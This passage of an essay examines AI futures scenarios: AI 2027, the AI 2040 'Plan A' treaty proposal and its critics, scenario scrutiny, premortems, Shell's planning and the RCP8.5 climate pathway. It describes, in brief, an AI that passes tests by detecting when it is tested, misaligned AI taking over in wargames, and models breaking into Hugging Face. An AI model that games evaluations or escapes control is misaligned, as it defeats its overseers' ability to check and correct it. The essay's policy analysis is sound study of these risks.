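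AI 2027 has a partial answer to both points. Its takeover begins inside the company that built the AI, where the work is writing code and running experiments on computers, so progress doesn't have to wait for cautious hospitals or banks. Agent-4 also passes its early tests, because it can tell when researchers are testing it. The scenario also allows for slow experiments. Its 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, do the thinking of 15 million researchers but speed up work on algorithms only fiftyfold, because there isn't enough computing power to try all their ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect much tighter limits.

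In November 2025, the two of them and several of AI 2027's authors published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to improve AI rapidly.

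Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with AI 2027 about whether strong AGI is close. AI 2027 argues that it could arrive within a few years and then transform the world very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades, and put more effort into making society resilient than into preparing for a sudden loss of control.

Both sides expect AI to look fairly normal until strong AGI, so most of the predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo scored for 2025 can't show who is right. METR's findings at Anthropic bear more directly on the disagreement. They support AI 2027 on how much AI can speed up its own development, but they do not settle how soon that speed turns into power outside the laboratory. It would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor if banks and armies handed critical work to new AI systems within months of their invention, and just as heavily against AI 2027 if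 a company built a superhuman AI researcher and then spent years waiting for experiments to finish.

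## Can writing a scenario expose the flaws in an AI policy?

Trying to describe how a policy for advanced AI would work in practice can expose flaws that aren't obvious in a one-paragraph summary. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed a test based on this idea, called scenario scrutiny. Under this test, anyone who recommends a policy should write a concrete, plausible story in which it makes the world better. If they can't, the policy is probably flawed.

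The writer starts from the present and keeps asking what happens next. At each step, the writer checks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that no actor is passing up a better move. For example, two countries in a story might agree to stop training larger AI models and keep their word for ten years. Each would gain a lead by cheating in secret, so the writer has to explain how the other would find out or what the cheater would lose. Actors may still behave foolishly if the writer explains why.

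One commenter on the proposal objected that this test assumes rational governments, and pointed to American tariffs and export controls that seemed to follow a president's whims. A writer can account for such decisions by counting pride among a leader's incentives. But pride can explain almost any decision, so the more a story relies on it, the less the test rules out.

### What the test is meant to find

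Some AI policy proposals have little substance. Someone who calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI may not know who would vote, or what would happen if a country lost a vote and withdrew. The AI Futures Project calls such phrases "applause lights" and thinks that an author who has to describe the policy in action will notice what is missing and can then add it.

Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. Governments might plan to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI because workers displaced by earlier machines eventually found new jobs. But AGI, unlike those machines, might also take the jobs people move into. If an accountant in a story loses her job to AI and retrains as an electrician, the writer has to say how many such jobs there are and how long automated researchers would need to build robots that can do them.

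A third example is the aim of beating China to AGI. The project quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do after winning. If China were a year behind and declared a national emergency, the United States could spend that year sabotaging Chinese laboratories, bombing them, selling China the technology, or simply enjoying fast economic growth. The aim of winning the race doesn't specify which of these very different policies to follow.

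The project's most debatable example is liability law, which would make AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. The project introduces the law into AI 2027 when OpenBrain must either keep using Agent-4 and risk losing control, or stop and lose its lead. The prospect of a lawsuit would hardly affect that decision, because a company that loses control of a superintelligence will not be taken to court.

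But this result depends on the story. The project accepts that liability might work well if the main danger were people misusing AI, since the courts would still be there afterwards. It also accepts that a modest policy need not solve the whole problem. For such policies, it suggests looking for a story in which the policy matters, then asking how unlikely the events had to be. This is a sensible check, but the writer usually favors the policy and so may judge the story too generously.

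The best evidence for the method is a mistake the project found in its own work. In a draft of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. The team then realised that neither country could easily check whether the other had paused, because much of the equipment needed did not exist. It added an earlier crash programme to develop the equipment, and moved this work up its list of things for governments to do now.

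Kokotajlo later described the problem more exactly in a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Countries could check a pause today by sending inspectors to touch the chips and confirm that they were cold, but then paying customers couldn't use the chips either. With the right devices, data centres could keep answering customers' questions while inspectors made sure that nobody was training a new model. He estimates that developing and making the first devices would cost less than $10 billion.

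### The costs of telling one story

Having a scenario is not enough to show that a policy is good. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A client shouldn't hire a builder just for having a blueprint, but can reasonably turn away one who has none.

The project acknowledges several drawbacks. A story doesn't show which parts its author is sure of, because it is awkward to write that the government nationalised AI "with 38% probability". Readers may argue over details that don't affect the conclusion. An official with ten minutes to spare would rather have a list of recommendations than a long narrative. Authors can also grow more confident because they have written so much, even though they glossed over the parts that confused them. The project worries most that authors and readers will fixate on one story and choose policies that work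 only in that story. Its remedies are footnotes, outside reviewers, and more scenarios with different starting points.

That last remedy brings scrutiny closer to scenario planning, but the project distinguishes the two. Scenario planning explores many possible futures, while scenario scrutiny tests and improves a single plan. Scrutiny is more like backcasting, because the author knows the story has to end well. The equilibrium test is meant to make it harder to reach that ending by a convenient route.

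### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project applied the method in full in July 2026 with *AI 2040*. The scenario is subtitled *Plan A* because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The earlier date was the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the work.

Kokotajlo sums up the plan in four principles. Governments should buy time by banning an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and so improve faster and faster. Companies should publish everything about how they train their models while keeping customers' conversations private. Several companies in several countries should be able to catch up with the leaders, so that nobody has a monopoly. And governments should be able to undo the build-up of computing power if the agreement breaks down.

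In the story, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and AI dominates the presidential election of 2028. The new president could let companies race, slow them by a few months, sabotage China's AI projects, or shut down AI development. In the main story the president instead offers China a deal, and training stops for about six months in 2029 while both countries set up inspections. Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team estimates inspectors could account for 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. The team calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent might reach a dangerous level after somewhat more than a decade, which is one reason not to stop for ever.

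AI then improves under supervision until, in the mid-2030s, it matches the best human experts in nearly every field. The countries pause development at that level. Billions of AI copies work on alignment inside guarded data centres, and the economy grows so fast that governments limit it to one doubling a year. By 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and everyone else lives on a "citizens' dividend". Around 2040, when researchers are satisfied that the AI systems are aligned, governments give the systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

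The plan includes an unusual safeguard called mutually assured compute destruction. America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the other country could easily seize them. Each country can also switch off the other's new chips remotely. If the agreement collapses, both fall back to roughly the computing power they had when they signed it.

The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did, there would be about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative he knows of is worse.

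A supplement called "Plan A assumptions" separates the recommendations from the predictions. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that everything in the story is a prediction of what would follow if governments adopted the main recommendations. Andy Masley, an early reviewer, said these predictions assume that AI progress is extremely rapid, alignment is currently very difficult, AI can readily replace human work, and governments handle all this well. He had no idea whether these assumptions were true, but was surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in what followed from them.

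Plan A would be a serious mistake if superintelligence is decades away. The early arrival of superintelligence is therefore a load-bearing assumption, meaning one whose failure would change the conclusion. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks most of the disagreement over Plan A is really about this assumption. Total transparency matters less than its place in the plan suggests, since one of the plan's authors has said a weaker version would also be compatible with Plan A.

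Alexander mentions another assumption that fits poorly with the equilibrium test. America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. Some of this is unavoidable, because a recommendation to a government has to show what would happen if the government followed it. The Government Office for Science avoids the problem by leaving its own government's policies out of its scenarios. But Plan A requires a wise decision in 2029 and then American policy that stays on course through the elections of 2032 and 2036. It exempts the American government from the test it applies to everyone else.

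Their tabletop exercises suggest that this matters. The team has run about ten games that begin with America and China already informally agreed on something like Plan A. These went much better on average than its usual games, which begin like AI 2027. In some of them, though, the players limited computing power without making research public, so they learned little about alignment. A new American administration then took office and lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening roughly twice. Because the games start after an agreement, they do not show whether the two countries would reach one.

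Kokotajlo thinks a wargame tests a plan harder than a written story does, because somebody has the job of breaking the plan. In an interview with Lawfare, he gave the example of Japan's preparations for the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one rehearsal, the officer playing the Americans placed their fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result, saying the Americans would not know the Japanese were coming, but the Americans did know.

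### Wishes and predictions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the project paid to criticise drafts, calls Plan A an optimistic forecast. Readers of such a forecast can't easily tell what the authors want from what they expect. For example, readers may not know whether the authors think handing control to AI in 2040 is the best possible outcome or only the best that is politically feasible. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover. He also advised the team to remove all dates after the agreement, because the right pace would depend on discoveries and votes that nobody can foresee.

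In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi replies that any story has to follow one path, and that critics would have mocked a plan without dates. That may be true, but Alexander's account supports Ngo. Alexander says that superintelligence follows soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AI systems wanted until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should let them have it. The year in the title is therefore partly a storytelling choice, though it's probably the detail people will remember best.

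Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to the format more broadly, because a scenario fixes certain assumptions and readers then have to argue within them. He thinks an author can quite easily design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. Stories also mix description, prediction and recommendation, and their detail can make them seem more coherent than they are. Krier prefers strategies that keep a government's options open.

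*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that coherent scenarios are very hard to write. The team often found that an idea it liked contradicted something else in the story, and had to give up one or the other. The response compares Plan A to the plans for the Normandy landings, which were soon overtaken by events but were essential for coordinating the invasion. It also argues that Plan A allows more trial and error than the present race does, because it adds ten years in which to experiment.

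The difficulty of writing a coherent story is a weaker defence than it sounds, because the writers set many of the limits they worked within when they decided what was plausible. Someone with Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI could work just as hard and write an equally coherent story in which the agreement is a waste of money.

The project admits that it could have separated description from recommendation more clearly, but calls the problem inherent in the format. It mainly argues that other formats are worse, because most AI policy papers let their authors avoid making any real claims about the future.

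This is a fair criticism of many policy papers. Nobody can disprove a call for responsible international cooperation, whereas an expert on the chip trade can dispute the figure of 98.5 per cent. But that figure comes from a supplement, which is ordinary analysis. Someone writing an abstract proposal could make the same claim in a numbered list and put a probability beside it, so specific claims about the future don't require a story. The story adds a sequence of events. The team noticed that the inspection equipment was missing because, in the story, the treaty came before anything that could enforce it.

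The defence also doesn't answer the complaint about mixing forecasts with wishes. If readers can't tell which of the two an event is, they can't hold the author to it, so an author can avoid commitment in a story as easily as in a vague paper. Krier seems to have been misled in this way. He read a remark that no central planner has authority over AI worldwide as a complaint about the current situation, but the authors say they meant it as a constraint on their plan. They count this among his misrepresentations, though some readers of the exchange thought they had also counted ordinary disagreements as misrepresentations.

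A label on each event would remove much of the confusion. For a few events, the team's interviews and posts already supply one.

| Event in Plan A | What the authors mean by it |
|---|---|
| Companies publish how they train their models | A recommendation |
| China accepts the deal | A prediction, if America offers it |
| Foreigners receive a smaller dividend than Americans | Mostly a prediction; Kokotajlo would like equal payments in the long run |
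| Superintelligence follows soon after the handover | A storytelling choice, according to Alexander |

### Objections to the plan itself

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn argues that the deal in Plan A is incomplete. Plan A explains in detail how each country could watch the other's research and destroy its computers, but not how they would settle a dispute over whether a new training method was too dangerous. In the story, countries bargain over such questions, and powerful countries have more influence. A government would surely want to know the rules for settling these disputes before giving its main rival the power to cripple its economy.

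Kokotajlo accepts that the process would be messy. He told 80,000 Hours that countries would bargain, threaten and plead, and that he hopes a more formal system would grow out of this. He thinks this would still be better than racing in secret. He may be right, but the gap shows that a story can hide a problem as well as reveal one. An author who needs several governments to make a wise decision can write that they made it, and most readers won't question it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly sympathetic review, points to a similar difficulty with the limits on robots, which it predicts will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

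1a3orn also doubts that China would feel any need for a deal. American AI models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, industrial robots and much else, and its leaders may not expect to lose. Kokotajlo answers that whichever country is falling behind will want an agreement more, so a stronger China would make America more interested in one. That is reasonable, but the two countries might never want a deal at the same time.

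Tom Davidson objects that if the deal fails, the computing power built under it would make an intelligence explosion much faster. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the new data centres to wooden towers that a city builds to help it study an approaching fire. Under Plan A the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses the project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks by 2033 (5² = 25 times as fast) and 14 hours by 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times as fast).

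When he spoke to Lawfare, Kokotajlo used a lower estimate, that 100 times the computing power makes research about ten times as fast. By that estimate, the explosion in 2040 would take between three and four days. That is much longer than 14 hours, but probably still too short for governments to hold a useful meeting about it.

Mutually assured compute destruction is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that anyone would carry it out. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects its enemy to strike back, whereas here the same fear would discourage a country from destroying a cheat's compute. If China caught America cheating, it could destroy America's new data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race. By then AI and robots would produce most of what both countries consume, and Davidson thinks that factories would also have to be destroyed,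 or the cheat could quickly rebuild. A president might well hesitate for a few days, which could be too long.

Davidson is, in effect, applying the equilibrium test where the story relies on a threat. He suggests freezing the supply of chips at first and letting AI improve through better software. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers his own version, because governments can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. A world that had kept building data centres could also run the most trustworthy kind of AI, even if it needed ten times as much computing power.

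Both critics could make such specific objections because Plan A is itself specific. Nobody could have calculated how fast a proposal as vague as "international cooperation on AI" might go wrong. But writing the story did not expose everything that its authors now regret. Kokotajlo wishes they had shown America regulating its own companies before approaching China, which he now considers both more plausible and a better strategy. He told 80,000 Hours that he had changed his mind mostly because of feedback from other people.

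### Starting from failure

The psychologist Gary Klein described an exercise called a premortem in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. A team that is about to begin a project imagines that the project has already failed badly. Each member spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. The leader then takes one reason from each person in turn until the lists run out. Klein recommends the exercise partly because people with doubts about a plan often keep quiet, and a premortem makes finding faults their job.

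Scenario scrutiny is probably better than a premortem at finding a missing step, because the author cannot reach the happy ending without it. A team imagining how an AI treaty failed might list cheating, a war and a hostile president without noticing that somebody had to invent the inspection equipment by 2029. A premortem is better at raising dangers that a hopeful author would rather leave out. It also takes far less time, since a team can hold one in an afternoon, while the AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on Plan A.

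Kokotajlo has done a small premortem by himself. When his interviewer at 80,000 Hours asked him to picture Plan A failing, he said the most likely failure was that regulators would approve a dangerous AI system in the early years because they wrongly thought it was safe. *AI 2040* has a branch in which this happens. The next most likely, he said, was a breakdown of the agreement, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI. These answers are useful, but a premortem gets much of its value from people who did not write the plan and would not otherwise have spoken up.

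A government considering Plan A could combine the two methods. It could give 20 officials the story up to the end of 2032, tell them that the agreement collapsed the following spring, and have each write down why before anyone spoke. If 15 wrote that the new president had cancelled it, the story's writers would know which year to rewrite.

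## How do scenarios persuade, and when does that mislead?

A premortem is meant for the team that holds it, but a published scenario also reaches governments, journalists and the public. These readers may never learn why the author wrote it or how likely the author thought it was, so they can easily mistake a worst case for a forecast, or a company's rehearsal for proof of a threat.

### Shell's outside audience

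Wack described Shell's scenarios as a way to change how the company's own managers saw the world. The historian Jenny Andersson, who studied his papers at Oxford for *Ghost in a Shell*, argues that Shell also wanted to change how everyone else saw the future of oil. By 1967 OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, was arguing that oil was limited and should be priced accordingly. In 1972 the Club of Rome's report *The Limits to Growth* warned that economic growth would run into physical limits. Shell feared that governments would respond by regulating oil companies more tightly.

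Some of Andersson's evidence comes from the scenarios themselves. Shell's 1967 exercise contrasted a "Belle Epoque", in which multinational companies dominated world trade, with a "world of internal contradictions", in which governments took charge of the oil market and the big oil companies disappeared. Andersson finds the same contrast between harmonious markets and chaotic state control in scenarios up to the 1990s. Scenario sets built on this contrast leave out a future in which governments regulate oil firmly and life goes on reasonably well.

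She also quotes planners who openly wanted to influence people. A 1971 Shell study of the Netherlands concluded that the company would benefit if the public stopped rejecting growth and took a "constructive and reasonable attitude". A 1979 paper on large industrial projects recommended involving local people early to "overcome firm resistance to a project" and make them feel they were "creating their own future". It acknowledged that this might look "manipulative".

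The evidence about governments is thinner. Andersson says Shell's first scenarios reached British and American policymakers and were meant to alert them to the threat from OPEC. But the document that records this is not in the archive, and she relies on the company's official history. The archive's papers also can't show whether the scenarios persuaded anyone, since a minister who worried about OPEC in 1972 could have got the idea from a newspaper.

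The official history, written by historians on Shell's payroll, is more flattering. By Andersson's account, it mainly presents a company that grew environmentally and socially responsible from the 1970s on, and other company histories and management books credit the scenarios with helping. She found no evidence in the archive that this was the scenarios' main purpose. She does not accuse Shell of using them to cast doubt on climate change. The archive contains almost nothing about the effects of burning fossil fuels, so it neither supports nor contradicts that charge. This gap proves little, because the archive is also missing a confidential report on the greenhouse effect that Shell's planners wrote in 1988.

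Shell had an interest in alarming governments, but that did not make its warning false. The price of oil more than quadrupled in 1973, and a minister who ignored the warning because it came from Shell would have made an expensive mistake.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate scientists need assumptions about future emissions to calculate future warming. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) described the highest of four standard pathways. In it, population grows fast, incomes grow slowly, technology improves modestly, and governments adopt no climate policies. By 2100, emissions triple, coal use rises fivefold, and the Earth absorbs an extra 8.5 watts per square metre compared with pre-industrial times, which is where the number in the name comes from.

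Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* that researchers chose this pathway to represent the top tenth of scenarios in the literature. That does not give it a 10 per cent chance of happening, just as CIGI's choice to include superintelligence in three of its five stories did not make superintelligence 60 per cent likely. To estimate the probability, Sarofim and colleagues combined 10,000 emissions projections, based on expert judgement, with 1,001 versions of a simple climate model. About 0.5 per cent of the resulting ten million runs passed 8.5 watts by 2100.

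Many people nevertheless came to treat RCP8.5 as the future to expect, partly because its makers had called it "a relatively conservative business as usual case". *Forecasts of the trend in global-mean temperature to 2100* (2020) quotes this phrase and uses RCP8.5 as its base case, on the grounds that it was the only one of the four pathways that left supply and demand to operate by themselves. *Weathering Adaptation* (2019), a study of how to plan electricity grids, calls RCP8.5 the "business as usual" trajectory, on which emissions keep rising at current rates. The study used RCP8.5 and a milder pathway largely because local climate data for California were easy to get for both.

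The confusion starts when readers take one possible future without climate policy as a prediction of what will happen without it. Modellers had published many futures without climate policy, some with total emissions as low as those of RCP4.5, a much milder pathway. But the standard set included only one, from the top of the range, so a reader looking for the default among the set's four pathways would have found an extreme one.

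Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters published the best-known criticism in *Nature* in January 2020. They asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that the worst case was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. In a later article, *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who write the scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. In *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment* (2020), Pielke and Ritchie point to the competing demands of different academic fields, which led people to confuse pathways for exploration with pathways for policy.

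Some climate scientists disagreed. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) reports that the pathway matched total historical emissions to within 1 per cent and was the best fit up to the middle of the century. This match is a good reason to use RCP8.5 for the next few decades but a poor guide to 2100, because, as Sarofim and colleagues note, emissions pathways take decades to diverge much. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, objected partly because a *Wall Street Journal* article that dismissed the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not think it would achieve much.

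The label mattered more than Schmidt expected. According to Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) concluded in 2022 that high-end scenarios are useful for exploring risks but should not be presented as business as usual. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), who designed the scenarios for the panel's next report, wrote in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that emissions this high "have become implausible". According to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*, President Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE" and said the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong.

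He was treating a scenario as a failed forecast, but some of the scientists who cited it had themselves been reading it as a forecast for years. Mann was right that opponents of climate policy would use the criticism, but the mislabelling gave them a stronger argument than the criticism did.

Retiring the pathway also has a drawback. Sarofim and colleagues put the chance of passing 8.5 watts at about 7 per cent by 2150, and a very hot scenario helps researchers measure how damage grows with temperature, even if it is unlikely.

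### "AI 2027" as a date

AI 2027 invited a similar misreading by putting a year in its title. Many readers remembered only that year, although the authors' median dates were later.

One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's proposal for scenario scrutiny, said Kokotajlo had told everyone there was a year left, or maybe two, before something irreversible happened, and asked why he wasn't campaigning harder. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable because it implied a confidence his team had never claimed. They had published probabilities spread over several years. He said his own median was 2028 and Lifland's, as far as he could remember, was 2030 or 2032.

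The reader was not persuaded. The project's own announcement had mentioned an intelligence explosion "in late 2027", and that date had become the team's "claim to fame". He suggested a front-page tracker showing how the forecast was changing.

Specialists can make mistakes too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in their RAND review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that Kokotajlo moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. By his own account, his date was already 2028 when the story came out. They list him among the people who gave them feedback, so if this is a mistake, the person best placed to notice it missed it.

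Kokotajlo complains that some critics accuse him of panicking and others of not panicking enough. The second accusation makes sense only if 2027 is a deadline. His defence is accurate, and readers could have confirmed it in the supplements. But the team chose the title, and far more people see a title than open a supplement.

### When a rehearsal becomes evidence

A scenario can also persuade people who know it isn't a forecast, if they take its existence as a sign that the danger is real. Lawson (2026) makes this complaint in *The Day After 2*, a response to Curi's report that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophe.

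Lawson thinks the companies are repeating a story from thirty years of warnings about cyberattacks. In that story, disaster is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards, unless the story scares it into acting sooner. Journalists then report the exercise, and readers conclude that the threat must be serious because such serious people are preparing for it, even though nobody has learned anything new about the attackers.

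The name "day after" comes from a 1983 television film about nuclear war. About 100 million Americans watched it, and President Reagan wrote in his diary that it had helped change his views. RAND borrowed the name in the 1990s for the exercises that "Robot Insurgency" descends from. In one of them, published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson notes that cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response in the present war. Other exercises from those decades took place in secret or on live television, and he regards some as little more than long advertisements for security companies.

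He sees the AI companies' exercises as partly marketing aimed at Congress. He concedes that planning for uncertain dangers is important, and that political scientists have made wargaming more systematic. His account fits less well with the executives Curi wrote about, who were holding their discussions privately. Somebody evidently talked to a journalist, but a company that only wanted publicity could have issued a press release.

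Even if Lawson is right about the motives, thirty years of warnings without a catastrophe do not show that the threat is unreal. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is a poor guide to whether the house is on fire, but the house can still burn down. How much the quiet years tell us depends on how likely the disaster was supposed to be. If a catastrophic cyberattack had a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of thirty years without one would be

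0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

or about 4 per cent, so the quiet years count heavily against anyone who gave that figure. If the yearly chance was 1 per cent, thirty quiet years would be the normal result, with a probability of 74 per cent. The remaining 26 per cent is also the chance of at least one such attack in the next thirty years, which is quite high enough to justify a rehearsal.

The sum assumes the yearly chance stays the same. People who worry about AI say it won't, because attackers are getting tools they never had. That could be true, but the claim needs evidence about the tools. An exercise can't supply that evidence, since its designers decide what the attackers can do.

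Kokotajlo's answer to a related charge, that AI risk is science fiction, shows how hard this problem is to escape. He writes that critics have been saying this for decades, but that it is getting harder to say with a straight face because the biggest technology companies announce that they will build superintelligence and the most cited AI scientists say it could kill everyone. This is fairly close to the inference Lawson objects to, that serious people are worried and so we should be too. The inference has some value because scientists who build these systems know things that outsiders don't, but their worry is useful mainly as a reason to ask what lies behind it. OpenAI's models actually broke into Hugging Face, as Cohen mentions, and that is better evidence than any number of scenario exercises.

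### Stories that change what they describe

A story about what people will do can change what they do, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts about AI attract money and talent, which may speed up its development, and pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment.

Sarma and colleagues' main example of a self-fulfilling forecast is Moore's Law. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, and the American chip industry then used this as the baseline for its technology plans. Companies expected to fall behind their rivals if they didn't keep up with the curve, so they all worked to stay on it. Moore himself called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think this effect can be useful, since a shared date for powerful AI could help safety researchers and regulators prepare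 together. But forecasters and AI companies also share friends and incentives, so they may all make the same mistake and then act on it.

Richard Ngo, who was paid to critique Plan A, thinks that stories which treat a race between the United States and China as the default can help bring one about. Plan A is meant to end such a race, but it describes two countries that don't trust each other and makes it look naive to think they might simply behave sensibly. Ngo expects AI to cause so much political trouble at home that both governments will become cautious about it. He compares the error to one made by the mathematician John von Neumann, who favoured a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Von Neumann's reasoning seemed to rule out peaceful coexistence, yet the two superpowers avoided nuclear war.

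Whether Ngo is right depends on what each government would do if it expected the other to hold back. Suppose each would race only if it put the chance of the other racing above 40 per cent. Both start at 30 per cent and hold back. Their officials then read a few convincing stories about the race, their estimates rise to 50 per cent, and both start racing. The stories would have come true because people believed them. But if each government would gain by racing no matter what the other did, the stories would make no difference, and leaving the race out of them would only hide the problem that a treaty has to solve.

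Nobody knows which of these describes Washington and Beijing. Ngo's argument best supports writing more than one kind of story, including some in which neither country races. It also applies to the happier half of Plan A, since officials who have read a detailed account of a deal may find it easier to imagine making one.

A warning can also help to prevent what it describes. *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* treats the end of RCP8.5 in this way, as a sign that action has worked. Hausfather and colleagues agree up to a point, and try to estimate how far. RCP8.5 leads to about 4.5°C of warming by 2100, and the new medium scenario, which follows current policies, to about 2.8°C. It would be wrong to credit climate action with the whole difference of 1.7°C, because the world was probably never heading for RCP8.5. The average of the published scenarios without climate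 policy is about 3.5°C, so a fairer figure for the progress is

3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7°C

This may be slightly too low, since many of those scenarios date from after 2011 and already include some of the fall in clean energy costs.

It is even harder to say how much of the 0.7°C is due to the warnings. Solar power became cheap partly because of research at Bell Labs in the 1950s and at the US Department of Energy in the 1970s, followed by German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s. All of that began before RCP8.5 appeared. Earlier climate warnings may deserve some of the credit, but RCP8.5 can't have contributed much.

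After each year without an AI takeover, a scenario's author could say the story helped prevent one, and a sceptic could say the story was wrong. To be convincing, the author would have to show that someone acted differently because of the story. For example, a security team might read about the theft of Agent-2 in AI 2027, find that its own alarms would have missed it, and fix them.

### What an author could disclose

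Readers could tell exploration from advocacy more easily if authors said whom they wanted to influence and what they wanted those people to do. Shell's planners wrote this down, but not for the public. When a reader asked Kokotajlo about it, he said his team's first priority is to get the ideas right, the second is to explain them engagingly to a wide audience, and influencing particular powerful groups comes "maybe third".

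Sarma and colleagues call for clearer disclosure of funding and institutional ties, and use FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability, to show what can happen without it. OpenAI paid for the test's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems found out about this only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's score. Sarma and colleagues disclose that RAND's own income and philanthropic gifts paid for their review, and that language models did most of the drafting.

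An author should also say how extreme a story is compared with the other possibilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues do this well. They designed their "High" scenario to be "as high as plausible", call plausibility a subjective judgement, and expect the extremes to be less likely than the middle scenarios. They also state a large artificial assumption, that climate change does not affect the societies in the scenarios, and explain that it matters most in the hottest ones. An author of a takeover story could be equally direct about assuming, for example, that no government passes a law.

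Readers can learn as much from the futures an author leaves out as from the ones included. An author who is exploring possibilities should be able to describe a plausible future in which their favourite policy turns out badly. If every story in a set recommends the same thing, the author is probably campaigning for it, which is fine as long as they admit it.

Disclosures only work if people repeat them along with the story. The subtitle of Riahi and colleagues' paper accurately describes RCP8.5 as "a scenario of comparatively high greenhouse gas emissions", but people who had never opened the paper still cited it as business as usual. A warning is therefore safest in the part that everybody repeats. Adding "or possibly later" to the title of "AI 2027" would have made the title worse, but it would have prevented readers from mistaking the year for a deadline.

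## How should an AI takeover scenario be written and judged?

An honestly labelled takeover scenario can still fail to help anyone make a decision. Planners have published criteria for judging scenarios, and one of the clearest lists is in the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures' *The Use of Scenario Analysis in Disclosure of Climate-Related Risks and Opportunities* (2017), which explains to companies how to test their plans against climate change. The Task Force, citing a 2001 World Bank paper, says scenarios should be plausible, consistent, relevant, challenging and distinct from one another.

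### Five tests for a takeover story

A scenario is plausible if its events are possible and its explanation of how and why they happen is believable. Readers should ask whether each step could happen, given what the AI can do by then and how the people around it would react. The story fails if the AI gains a new power whenever the plot needs one, for example if an AI that has shown no talent for persuasion suddenly talks a general into handing over an army.

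In a consistent scenario, every action has a reaction and any break with present trends has an explanation. The people and the AI systems should also keep the same abilities and motives throughout. A story fails this test if its AI fools every inspector in the spring but forgets to erase a record in the autumn only because the author needs somebody to find it.

A scenario's relevance depends on its reader. A minister could ask which of this year's decisions would look different after reading it. If every option open to the minister leads to the same ending, or only a foreign company's choice matters, the scenario doesn't help the minister, though it might still help the company.

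A challenging scenario contradicts something its readers believe, so its author should be able to name that belief. Officials who expect AI to turn out like the internet will find almost any takeover story challenging. People who work on AI safety may have read dozens of these stories, and one that only confirms what they expect doesn't challenge them. They would probably learn more from a believable story in which AI spreads slowly and nothing terrible happens.

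Readers can judge distinctness only by comparing the stories in a set. Five stories are not distinct if they feature different companies and attacks but all assume fast progress and an AI with hidden aims. The Task Force also recommends that every company include at least one scenario in which warming stays at around 2°C. A similar rule for AI would require at least one scenario without a takeover.

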